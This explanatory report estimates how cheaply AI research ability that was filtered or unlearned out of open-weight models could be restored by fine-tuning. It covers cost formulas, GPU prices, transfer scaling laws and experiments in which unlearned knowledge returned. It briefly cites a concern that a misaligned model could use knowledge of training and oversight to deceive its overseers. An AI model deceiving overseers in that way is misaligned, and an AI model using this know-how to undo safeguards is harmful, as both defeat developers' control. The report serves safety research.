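# The cost of fine-tuning withheld AI research ability back into open-weight models

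## What is withheld, who would restore it, and what counts as restored

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. It gets its abilities from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer adjusts the model's parameters until it is good at predicting the text in a corpus, which often contains hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone can download, run and alter.

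A developer who wants a model to be bad at a subject can filter the corpus, which means removing documents on that subject before pretraining starts. One candidate for removal is machine learning research, on the theory that a model trained without it would be of little use for building other AI systems. But if the model's weights are open, anyone who has them can train it further. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, costs far less than pretraining, and the dataset can consist of the material the developer removed. If fine-tuning is cheap enough, the filter is only a minor obstacle to restoring the ability.

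Filtering training data takes little computing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that removes text about dangerous biology. A keyword search clears about nine documents in ten, and a small model trained to classify text examines the rest, which contain two or more listed terms. The pipeline used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. Anthropic scored every document in a corpus for harmfulness and dropped those above a threshold. It could move the threshold to trade safety against usefulness.

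Filtering is appealing because it aims to leave a model without certain knowledge, rather than train it to refuse questions. EleutherAI's blog post on the O'Brien study, *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example of a model without the knowledge to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help someone make one even if it never refuses a question. *Position*, by Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), draws the same distinction between suppressing a capability and removing it. Refusal training mostly suppresses capabilities, and unlearning, which alters a finished model so that it no longer shows some knowledge, often leaves traces of that knowledge. Filtering aims to remove the capability, but the developer must find nearly all the documents that give rise to it, and tracing a capability back to documents is an unsolved research problem.

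### Why make a model bad at AI research

The worry is recursive self-improvement, which *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which then creates a better one still, and so on. The idea is old, but Conitzer argues that current models' abilities in programming, mathematics and long stretches of coherent work have made it plausible, and AI companies have begun to pursue it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the process as a loop in which present capability raises the productivity of later research after a delay. Only part of that gain survives testing, training and deploying the next system, and each further improvement may be harder to find. A model that is poor at AI research would contribute little gain at the start of the loop, however good it was at medicine or law.

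That is why some people see a commercial future for such models. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes an international agreement that would closely oversee companies' training runs but still let them earn large profits from "AI that cannot do AI R&D". Anthropic tried a different kind of restriction on its closed model Claude Fable 5. It covertly limited the model's use for AI research until researchers and developers objected, according to Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

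### The proposal to drop machine learning papers

The idea of filtering out this research goes back to a forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. (Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) The post's author was worried about deception rather than the loop above. To deceive its overseers, a misaligned model would need to know that it was a model in training, how training works, what its overseers reward and how they might look inside it. Most of this information is in the training data, and the author proposed removing it because a model could hardly derive it from scratch, in the author's view. A crude version would drop the main alignment forums and the machine learning section of arXiv, the server where researchers post their papers. The author guessed that this would remove about 80% of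 the relevant material.

The author expected large safety gains "at almost no general capability cost". The argument was mostly that alignment discussion is a tiny share of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and that developers already discard other good text for legal reasons. The author was more confident about the forums than about the papers, because training on code may improve a model's general reasoning, and machine learning papers, which are dense and careful, might do the same.

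Experiments in other fields give the claim some support. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities after filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text and found no damage to distant subjects but a slight loss in biology, which is closely related to medicine. The subjects closest to machine learning are programming, statistics and mathematics, which are much of what customers pay for, so even a slight loss there would matter more than one in biology.

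Another objection in the post is that many researchers hope to use AI to help with alignment research, and a filtered model would be a poor assistant. The author proposed pretraining without the material, checking that the model is safe, and then fine-tuning it on alignment research under close watch. This plan relies on fine-tuning to restore the missing knowledge at a tolerable cost. Releasing the weights would let anyone, not just the developer, do the same.

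One commenter thought removing whole sites was too crude and suggested removing only narrow topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception. That might serve the author's purpose. But a filter meant to limit research ability has to be broad, because a narrow one would leave in texts on training methods and do almost nothing to make a model worse at AI research.

### Knowledge and skill

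"AI research ability" covers two things that a filter may affect differently. The first is knowledge, meaning what a model can state, such as architectures, training methods and published results. One example is LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves memory by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. A single paper explains how LoRA works, and a model either has that fact available or doesn't.

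Skill is the ability to design, run and debug experiments. For example, in *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, working as an agent (a model that operates a computer by itself), ten hours and one chip to make a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, better at writing Python functions. The agent's first training run used about 203,000 examples and hit a time limit at 38%, after nearly six hours. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and doubled the batch size (the number of examples processed at once), and this run finished. The test program then crashed because a file was missing. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 needs an extra configuration file because it handles images as well as text, and downloaded the file. The small model went from solving none of the test problems to solving 37.3%.

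Very little of that is in research papers. It resembles ordinary software work, and the code, manuals and bug reports that teach it would probably survive a filter aimed at machine learning research. A model can also have the knowledge without the skill. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) watched leading models try to train smaller ones. Some ran LoRA repeatedly on tiny datasets and overlooked the setting that controls when the trained model stops writing. Others kept changing the training recipe without checking any failed answers to see what was wrong.

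O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well on precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, and poorly on general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any specific facts. Research skill requires some precise facts, but much of it is general competence applied to a particular kind of problem. If they are right, filtering would remove less skill than knowledge, and there would be less skill to restore. To give the model more research skill than the unfiltered version had, a restorer would need to train it on records of experiments made as they were carried out, including the mistakes, as well as on papers.

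### Who would do the restoring

The price of restoration means little without a buyer, and three kinds are worth keeping apart.

A hobbyist can rent a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, for $2.50 to $3 an hour, according to Rank and colleagues. Ten hours therefore cost at most about $30, and $1,000 buys well over 300 hours. Computing rarely stops a hobbyist, at least with small models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps already has the code and expertise to continue for thousands. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, and note that the datasets and tests they used for dangerous biology had cost their makers more than $200,000. Some people also don't know how to fine-tune a language model, although an agent like the one that rescued the Gemma run can now supply part of that knowledge.

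A funded start-up or a university group has engineers, a cluster of chips and money for access to stronger models. Gao and colleagues, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Tsinghua University and ByteDance, are roughly this kind of restorer, with a large company behind them. They built several hundred practice tasks in model training, recorded leading models working on them, discarded the bad recordings and fine-tuned two open-weight models on the rest. A hobbyist could copy the fine-tuning step if someone else published the recordings.

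A rival laboratory or a state can pretrain its own models, so it does not need the filtered weights. It would repair them only if that cost less than training an unfiltered model from the start. Filtering can deny such an actor very little, so most of the uncertainty about cost concerns the first two groups.

### What counts as restored

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, give a usable definition. A filtered model has recovered when, after fine-tuning, it performs as well as the unfiltered model on the metric in question. The unfiltered model here is a twin, with the same size and recipe, whose corpus still contained the removed material. With $s$ for the score on the chosen measure, the share of the gap that fine-tuning has closed is

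$$R = \frac{s_{\text{fine-tuned}} - s_{\text{filtered}}}{s_{\text{unfiltered}} - s_{\text{filtered}}}$$

so that $R = 0$ before any fine-tuning and $R = 1$ at recovery. The definition ignores what happens to the retained domain, everything the model should still be good at, so a model can count as recovered while it has become slightly worse elsewhere. It also requires the twin. Researchers can train one, but a stranger who downloads a filtered model usually has nothing to compare it with, and will simply ask whether the model is now good enough for the job.

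The compute needed to restore a withheld ability depends on the metric used to measure it. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the same kind of data for two measures. Restoring its ability to predict hidden parts of virus proteins took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). That was between two and five times as much compute as the 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs needed to restore its ability to predict the effects of mutations. Each restoration cost less than $80.

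There are at least three ways to measure recovered AI research ability. The cheapest is held-out loss, the error a model makes in predicting text it has not seen, in this case machine learning papers. It is precise enough to show small changes. Rathi and Radford, who worked with medical text, counted a filtered model as recovered when fine-tuning had brought its loss level with the unfiltered model's. But predicting papers well is quite different from doing research. Rathi and Radford call loss a proxy, and one of their filtering methods acts on it directly, so they also tested their largest models with exam questions and free-text answers.

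Factual questions come closer to testing what people mean by knowledge, but a model can beat chance on them without knowing the subject. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Scores also depend on whether the model can look things up. Their filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and working researchers can nearly always look things up.

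Completed research tasks are the measure most directly relevant to the worry about self-improvement. PostTrainBench, the test behind the Gemma example, scores an agent by how much it improves four small models on seven benchmarks. The test is slow and comparatively expensive, with up to $840 of chip time for one full round, and its results vary a good deal between runs. They also depend on the software around the model. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 with OpenAI's own agent program and 7.7 with an open-source one, a difference unrelated to training data. A restorer could gain a lot on this measure without any fine-tuning, or restore all the missing knowledge and see little change because the software was poor. The benchmark also covers only post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining, so it does not test whether a model can invent a new architecture.

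As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that filtered machine learning research out of a corpus and then measured, by any of these standards, what it took to restore the ability. The nearest plan is to filter out discussion of AI safety and watch how the model's behaviour changes. O'Brien described it in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* as being in its early stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how text about AI in the corpus affects a model's alignment, but does not measure research ability.

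The evidence on cost is indirect. The computing needed for a fine-tuning run can be calculated from the size of the model and the amount of text. Some experiments have removed knowledge from finished models. Others have filtered medicine and biology out of the training data for language models, or viruses out of the data for protein and genome models. Both kinds show how quickly missing knowledge returns. For skill, the best evidence comes from groups that trained open-weight models to do AI research. Machine learning had not been filtered out of those models' training data, so the results show the cost of adding skill to a model that already knows the field. A filtered model would have to learn the field as well.

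## How the cost of fine-tuning is calculated

Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining on much less text, so one formula prices both. For each token of training text, the model first makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations (FLOPs). The training program then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, because at every layer the program must compute how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. That adds four operations, for six in total. For a model with $N$ parameters and a dataset of $D$ tokens, counting every pass over the data, the total is

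$$C \approx 6ND$$

A dense model uses every parameter for every token. The largest open-weight models are sparse and use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The unused experts do no arithmetic, so $N$ counts only the active parameters.

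The formula also ignores most of the work of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the same text. Maiwald and colleagues therefore use $(6N + 12Lsd)D$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is their width and $s$ is the number of tokens the model processes at once. For a dense model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the extra term adds about 8% when $s$ is 2,048 and more than doubles the total when $s$ is 32,768. Someone restoring the ability can cut research papers into short pieces, but a record of an agent's day of experiments may lose its value for training if cut. The examples below use the simpler formula.

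### From operations to dollars

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that is usual for training. Real runs reach only part of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Engineers call the part they reach utilisation. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, assume 34%. They consider this conservative, since Meta measured 38% to 43% when training its Llama 3 models. They also assume a rental price of $4 per H100-hour. The number of GPU-hours is then

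$$\frac{6ND}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.34 \times 3600} \approx \frac{6ND}{1.21 \times 10^{18}}$$

An hour's rent thus buys about 1.2 exaFLOPs, and an exaFLOP costs about $3.30.

The $4 rate is somewhat high for late 2026. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Together AI, which rents out chips and runs fine-tuning jobs, lists H100s in its *Pricing* at $3.99 an hour on demand, or $2.00 if the company can take them back at any time. A restorer who can tolerate interruptions might therefore pay half of what the formula gives for the same computing.

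The smaller of the two examples is the 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text. They later fine-tuned it on up to 305 million tokens of the biology text they had removed. Fine-tuning on all 305 million tokens takes $6 \times 6.9 \times 10^9 \times 305 \times 10^6 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or a little over 10 GPU-hours, and costs about $42. O'Brien and colleagues reported that four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. From this, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run that updates every parameter takes nearly 10 chip-hours, or $50 at the H200's higher price, which is close to the calculated figure.

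A model that people would want for AI research is much larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens (perhaps 100,000 research papers, at 10,000 tokens each) would take $2.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about 243 GPU-hours, and cost about $970. Ten billion tokens would cost ten times as much. The table applies the same assumptions to other models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

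| Model | Active parameters | GPU-hours for 1 billion tokens | Cost of 1 billion tokens | Cost of 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' model | 6.9 billion | 34 | $140 | $1,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 64 | $260 | $2,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 159 | $630 | $6,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 243 | $970 | $9,700 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 516 | $2,100 | $21,000 |

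DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which at the same rates would take about 8 million GPU-hours, or $32 million. Both costs are proportional to the number of parameters, so fine-tuning on ten billion tokens costs 0.03% as much as pretraining, whatever the size of the model. Even if a filtered V4-Pro needed 1% of its pretraining tokens (330 billion) to recover, the computing would cost about $320,000. A rival laboratory that could pretrain its own model would still save a great deal of money by repairing this one instead, provided the repaired model was as good.

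### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the cost of one successful run on chips that are always busy. Judging by Together AI's fine-tuning prices, it underestimates the real cost by much more for sparse models than for dense ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model, the company charges $2.03 per million tokens, about one and a half times the calculated $1.39. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it charges about twice the calculated cost. For a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a sparse model, it charges $6.00, 23 times the calculated 26 cents. Kimi K2.6, a successor of Kimi K2, costs $15 per million tokens, so a billion tokens would cost $15,000 and ten billion would cost $150,000.

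These prices seem to follow a model's total parameters more than its active ones. Together AI charges $1.05 for both Qwen3.5 27B, which uses all 27 billion of its parameters on every token, and Qwen3.5 35B A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion. Parameters that aren't used for a token require no computation, but they still take up memory.

Fine-tuning also needs far more memory than running a model. AdamW, a common training algorithm, stores a high-precision copy of each parameter and two running averages that guide its next adjustment. Together with the working copy and the latest gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameter), this usually comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 26 terabytes for all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the restorer would have to rent at least 320 at once. In theory, this cluster would process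 a billion tokens in about 46 minutes, but the restorer would also pay its rate of $1,280 an hour for time spent working out why a job crashed.

LoRA reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning because it keeps running averages only for the few weights it adds. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, applies LoRA to customers' models on its own clusters, and automatically allocates the hardware and recovers from errors, according to SiliconANGLE's launch coverage (2025). By December 2025 it could fine-tune Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so a hobbyist can fine-tune a model of that size without renting a cluster. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) estimates that Tinker charges roughly two to four times the cost of raw computing for small models, but considers it cheap for large sparse ones.

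Sparse models also use the chips less efficiently. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared small models that differed only in their number of experts. Average utilisation fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32, and the 32-expert models typically took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours. The effect can be larger in a very big model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute fine-tuning every parameter of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend chips. With the open-source recipe, utilisation was 11.67%. Communication between chips took 52% of the profiled working time, and the model's unusual attention mechanism ran slowly on this hardware. The team rearranged how the chips shared the work and rewrote the slowest routines, partly with an AI agent, which raised utilisation to 34.22%. This is almost exactly the assumed figure, but reaching it required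 a specialist team. At 11.67% utilisation, the $970 run would cost about $2,800.

That accounts for a factor of three, but Together AI's prices for sparse models are more than 20 times the calculated cost. The rest presumably covers spare capacity, profit and the memory that holds idle experts. A well-equipped start-up could avoid some of this, but a hobbyist probably couldn't.

### Trial runs, data and people

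The Shenzhen team also had to find out what to train on. It wanted the model to be better at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocation, and developed its method on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It compared sets of 3,000, 10,000 and 50,000 synthetic examples. Training on 10,000 raised some scores but left the model worse than the original on two other tests, and training on 50,000 did not fix that. So the team went back to the 10,000 examples, had one AI tool repair them and another review the repairs, and then checked the answers with a program that solves such problems. This left 8,881 examples. The team added 10% to 15% general material to keep the model from losing other abilities.

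Flash scored highest when the team trained it on a large body of text about the field before training it on worked examples. On a test of whether the model sets up problems correctly, the worked examples alone raised its score from 34% to 49%, while the text followed by the same examples raised it to 59%. A restorer who trains on both papers and records of experiments would need separate trials for each, and the formula omits these trials because it covers only the final run.

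*Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how best to design sparse models, used about 32,000 GPU-hours for its main experiments and another 9,500, an extra 30%, for preliminary ones. A restorer who needs only one good model could easily spend more on trials than on the final run, although many trials can use a smaller model or a fraction of the data.

Testing can cost almost as much as training: the chip time for a full round of PostTrainBench can come close to the price of training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a billion tokens. For small models, labour costs more than either. The biology run cost $42, which is less than most engineers would accept for an hour's work. Data can cost even more. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimates because most virus sequences are in public databases, but they warn that this may not be true in other fields. The datasets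 and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost their makers nearly 5,000 times as much as the run.

Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes a third of the arithmetic of training on it, because there is no backward pass. But the model generates tokens one after another, and the chips must fetch parameters from memory again for each one, so utilisation is usually poor. Together AI charges $3.96 for a million tokens generated by a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about four times the calculated cost of training on them. This retail price includes a profit, but it suggests that generating attempts can easily cost more than training on them.

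In AI research, an attempt also includes the experiments that the model runs. The agent that tuned Gemma had one chip for ten hours, which costs $40 at the assumed rate. The experiments for a thousand such attempts would cost $40,000, not counting the cost of updating the agent's own parameters. Shorter practice tasks would reduce this cost, but restoring skill by reinforcement learning could still cost far more than restoring knowledge by training on papers.

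### How much text a filtered model would need

All of these prices depend on how many tokens a filtered model needs, which the formula does not predict. The closest thing to a theory of this comes from *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, an OpenAI study by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) of how much a model's earlier training helps it learn something new. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. They trained some only on Python, and others first on English text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, before fine-tuning them on Python.

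They then asked how much more Python a model without any pretraining would have needed to do as well. They call this the effective data transferred, $D_T$. As long as Python was scarce, it followed a simple rule:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and $N$ is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on text, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. When the pretraining data also included other programming languages, $k$ rose to 210,000 and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096, while $\beta$ stayed the same. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and its pretraining on text was worth about 1,000 times that amount in additional Python.

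A model without machine learning papers is in a similar position, since it still has programming, mathematics and statistics to build on, and these should help a lot. Hernandez and colleagues estimated that a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), before it saw any Python, would do as well as one trained from scratch on 370 million characters of it. With other programming languages in its pretraining, the figure was 4.1 billion characters. If their numbers for Python carried over to biology, fine-tuning on the 305 million tokens from the first example would be as effective as training from scratch on roughly five times as much text if the model had been pretrained on general text, and eight times as much if the pretraining mix had included closely related subjects.

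The small value of $\alpha$ also means that the first data matter most. With $\alpha$ at 0.096, someone restoring the ability with only a hundredth of the available text would lose only about a third of the transferred data. The law therefore predicts that a filtered model will improve quickly at first and then slowly. Someone who just wants a useful model may be able to stop long before it matches an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

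Its prediction about model size is harder to apply. A model ten times as large gets 2.4 times as much out of the same fine-tuning data, which would make large filtered models easier to repair. But that figure applies to reaching a fixed level of performance, and the unfiltered twin also improves with size. A larger filtered model may therefore learn faster and still have a larger gap to close, as Maiwald and colleagues found with proteins.

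The law may also fail near the end of a recovery. It fits only when fine-tuning data are scarce, meaning at most a tenth of what a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. With more data than that, Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining could do harm. Their smallest pretrained models never caught up with models trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed. The researchers call this ossification and suggest that early training can leave the parameters in a state that adapts badly to new data. If the same happened to a filtered model, fine-tuning might never complete the recovery. However, the researchers saw ossification only in small models and thought that large ones might behave differently.

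A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), prefers another formula, which predicts the loss itself:

$$L = (G + A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

In this version $p$ is the amount of pretraining and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data, and the exponents differ from those above. As pretraining grows, the term with $A$ shrinks towards zero but $G$ remains, so $G$ represents the part of a subject that a model can learn only from text on the subject itself. A large $G$ helps a developer who filters, because the model cannot make up for the missing papers with more code and mathematics. $G$ would have to be measured for machine learning research, since the values for Python or biology may not predict it well.

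Hernandez and colleagues suspected that stray Python in their English text explained part of the head start, so in a side experiment they added a known amount, 0.3% of the corpus. The effective amount of Python rose 4.5-fold, when it should only have doubled if stray code were the whole explanation. A small amount of pretraining text on a subject can thus be worth several times its size, so a filter that let through even a few machine learning papers per thousand documents might leave much less to restore than the amount it removed suggests.

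The theory only concerns how well a model predicts text. Hernandez and colleagues tested a single target, Python, and say it is unclear whether their findings extend to reinforcement learning. The law can help estimate how many papers a filtered model would have to train on, but not how many experiments it would have to practise on.

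## Experiments that removed knowledge after training

To test a data filter, researchers have to pretrain a model on the filtered data, and usually a second one on the unfiltered data for comparison. Unlearning starts from a finished model and can take less than an hour on one chip, so far more experiments have tried to restore unlearned knowledge than filtered knowledge. In these experiments, restoring the knowledge took very little fine-tuning, mainly because most unlearning methods leave much of it in the model.

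Many of these experiments use WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test with 4,157 multiple-choice questions. Good unlearning should lower a model's score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, without lowering its scores on other subjects.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method now called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It is still one of the most widely used, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026).

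As a language model processes a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes it to the next layer. This list is the token's representation. RMU changes the representations at one chosen layer. The developer draws a random direction $u$, keeps it fixed, and fine-tunes the model on a mix of target-domain text and ordinary text to minimise

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{target}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{retained}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retained}}) \rVert^2$$

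Here $h$ is the representation in the model being changed and $h_0$ is the representation in the original model. The first term pulls the representations of all target-domain text towards the same meaningless point, $c$ times $u$. The second keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. After this training, the later layers receive much the same input for every text in the target domain. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, describes an RMU model that answered a question about influenza with "The" and a long run of blank lines.

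In the first version of the method, Li and colleagues calculated the direction from two prompts instead of choosing it at random. One prompt told the model that it was a novice in the field, and the other that it was an expert. This version lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep.

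Li and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the model's representations did barely better than guessing, and an automated search for a prompt that would elicit an answer produced gibberish after seven hours. They concluded that the method did not merely hide the knowledge. But they had closed models in mind, where a company can apply unlearning again after a customer has fine-tuned the model, which a developer cannot do once the weights are public.

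### Hidden or erased

The note on RMU compared an RMU model's representations with the original model's and found that, on hazardous questions, the RMU model added one large vector to its representations. Cancelling this vector, without any further training, closed about 71% of the gap to the original model in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Because part of the gap remained, RMU seems to do some deeper damage as well.

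*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a reason why fine-tuning undoes RMU so easily. A model's representations vary much more along some directions than others. RMU makes large changes along the directions of greatest variation, and further training readily reverses those changes.

Very little fine-tuning may be enough to restore removed knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on an RMU model that scored 29.9% in biology. After fine-tuning on a handful of examples of material it was supposed to retain, the model scored 62.4%, closing 94% of the gap to the original model's 64.4%. A handful of examples could not have contained the answers to more than a thousand questions.

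### Telling old knowledge from new

If fine-tuning an unlearned model on biology raises its biology score, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught the subject again. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish the two in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. Knowing when other events happened does not tell you whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. They made the model unlearn all of these facts, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If the facts are truly independent, this fine-tuning cannot teach the held-back answers, so any that return must have been in the weights all along.

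The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. Besides the years, Deeb and Roger used exam questions from unrelated subjects and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which runs training in reverse on the target text while training normally on other text. They used ordinary prose for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing, because good unlearning should remove a fact regardless of the form in which it is tested.

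They measured recovery as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

For all three methods and all three sets of real facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had removed no more than 5% of the model's accuracy on retained subjects. The rate counts correct guesses, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original model scored 65%, pure guessing would give a recovery rate of 38%, and a rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained subjects fell to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of the years.

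They checked the test with invented birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on the held-back birthdays after training on the others, so that training taught it very little about the held-back ones. In another check, they taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, which guaranteed that the information was still in the first half. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and fine-tuning quickly raised it to 83%.

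Two unlearning methods worked better on invented birthdays that the whole model had learned by fine-tuning. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 35%, although it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial than knowledge from pretraining and therefore easier to remove. If so, experiments on invented facts overstate how durable unlearning is for knowledge from pretraining.

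Feng and colleagues point out that facts in tests of this kind may look independent without being so. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions about some of the invented authors in a popular question set. Its score on the other authors rose significantly, although it came out before the question set and could not have known anything about them. It had presumably picked up patterns in how the questions were written. Deeb and Roger ruled this out for the birthdays, but for the real facts they had no comparison model that lacked the knowledge, so some of the 88% may be new learning. It is unlikely that most of it is, since knowing the year of one event helps so little in guessing the year of another.

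The test works only on facts, which is a more serious limitation for AI research. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as coding does not divide into independent parts, because practice on one half improves the other. Their results therefore do not show whether unlearning hides or erases the ability to design and debug an experiment.

### How quickly scores return

*Where, What, and How to Forget*, a November 2026 paper by Das and Roy, gives more recent figures. They made Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model, unlearn hazardous biology in four ways, then fine-tuned each version on 100 examples from that domain. The simplest method was gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the target text badly. Their own method, LOCUS, finds the parts of the model that contribute most to hazardous answers. It then removes the directions within those parts that distinguish hazardous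 questions from harmless ones, and continues unlearning there while trying to avoid damaging other abilities. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.8% on the biology part of WMDP.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps | Share of gap closed after 25 steps | Share closed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 85% | 99% |
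| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 58.2% | 64.1% | 73% | 97% |
| Representation-based | 42.3% | 55.6% | 63.8% | 59% | 96% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% | 25% | 76% |

After LOCUS, the model needed about 50 steps to regain half of what it had lost, compared with about 10 after gradient ascent. Das and Roy describe this as recovery "delayed rather than prevented", and the delay adds very little to the cost. One phase of LOCUS runs for 100 training steps, which took 11.5 minutes on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. At $4 an hour, that is 77 cents, and 100 steps of fine-tuning to restore the knowledge should cost about the same. Even a method that multiplied the number of steps by a hundred would add less than $100 for a model of this size.

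LOCUS also casts doubt on the evidence that Li and colleagues relied on. Das and Roy trained classifiers to read the answers from the model's middle layers. The classifiers were right about 68% of the time after gradient ascent, but only about 31.5% after LOCUS, which is close to guessing. Fine-tuning still closed three quarters of the gap, so knowledge may be recoverable from the weights even when a simple classifier cannot find it in the representations. However, Das and Roy did not use independent facts, so part of the recovery may be new learning.

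### When deleted rules really disappear

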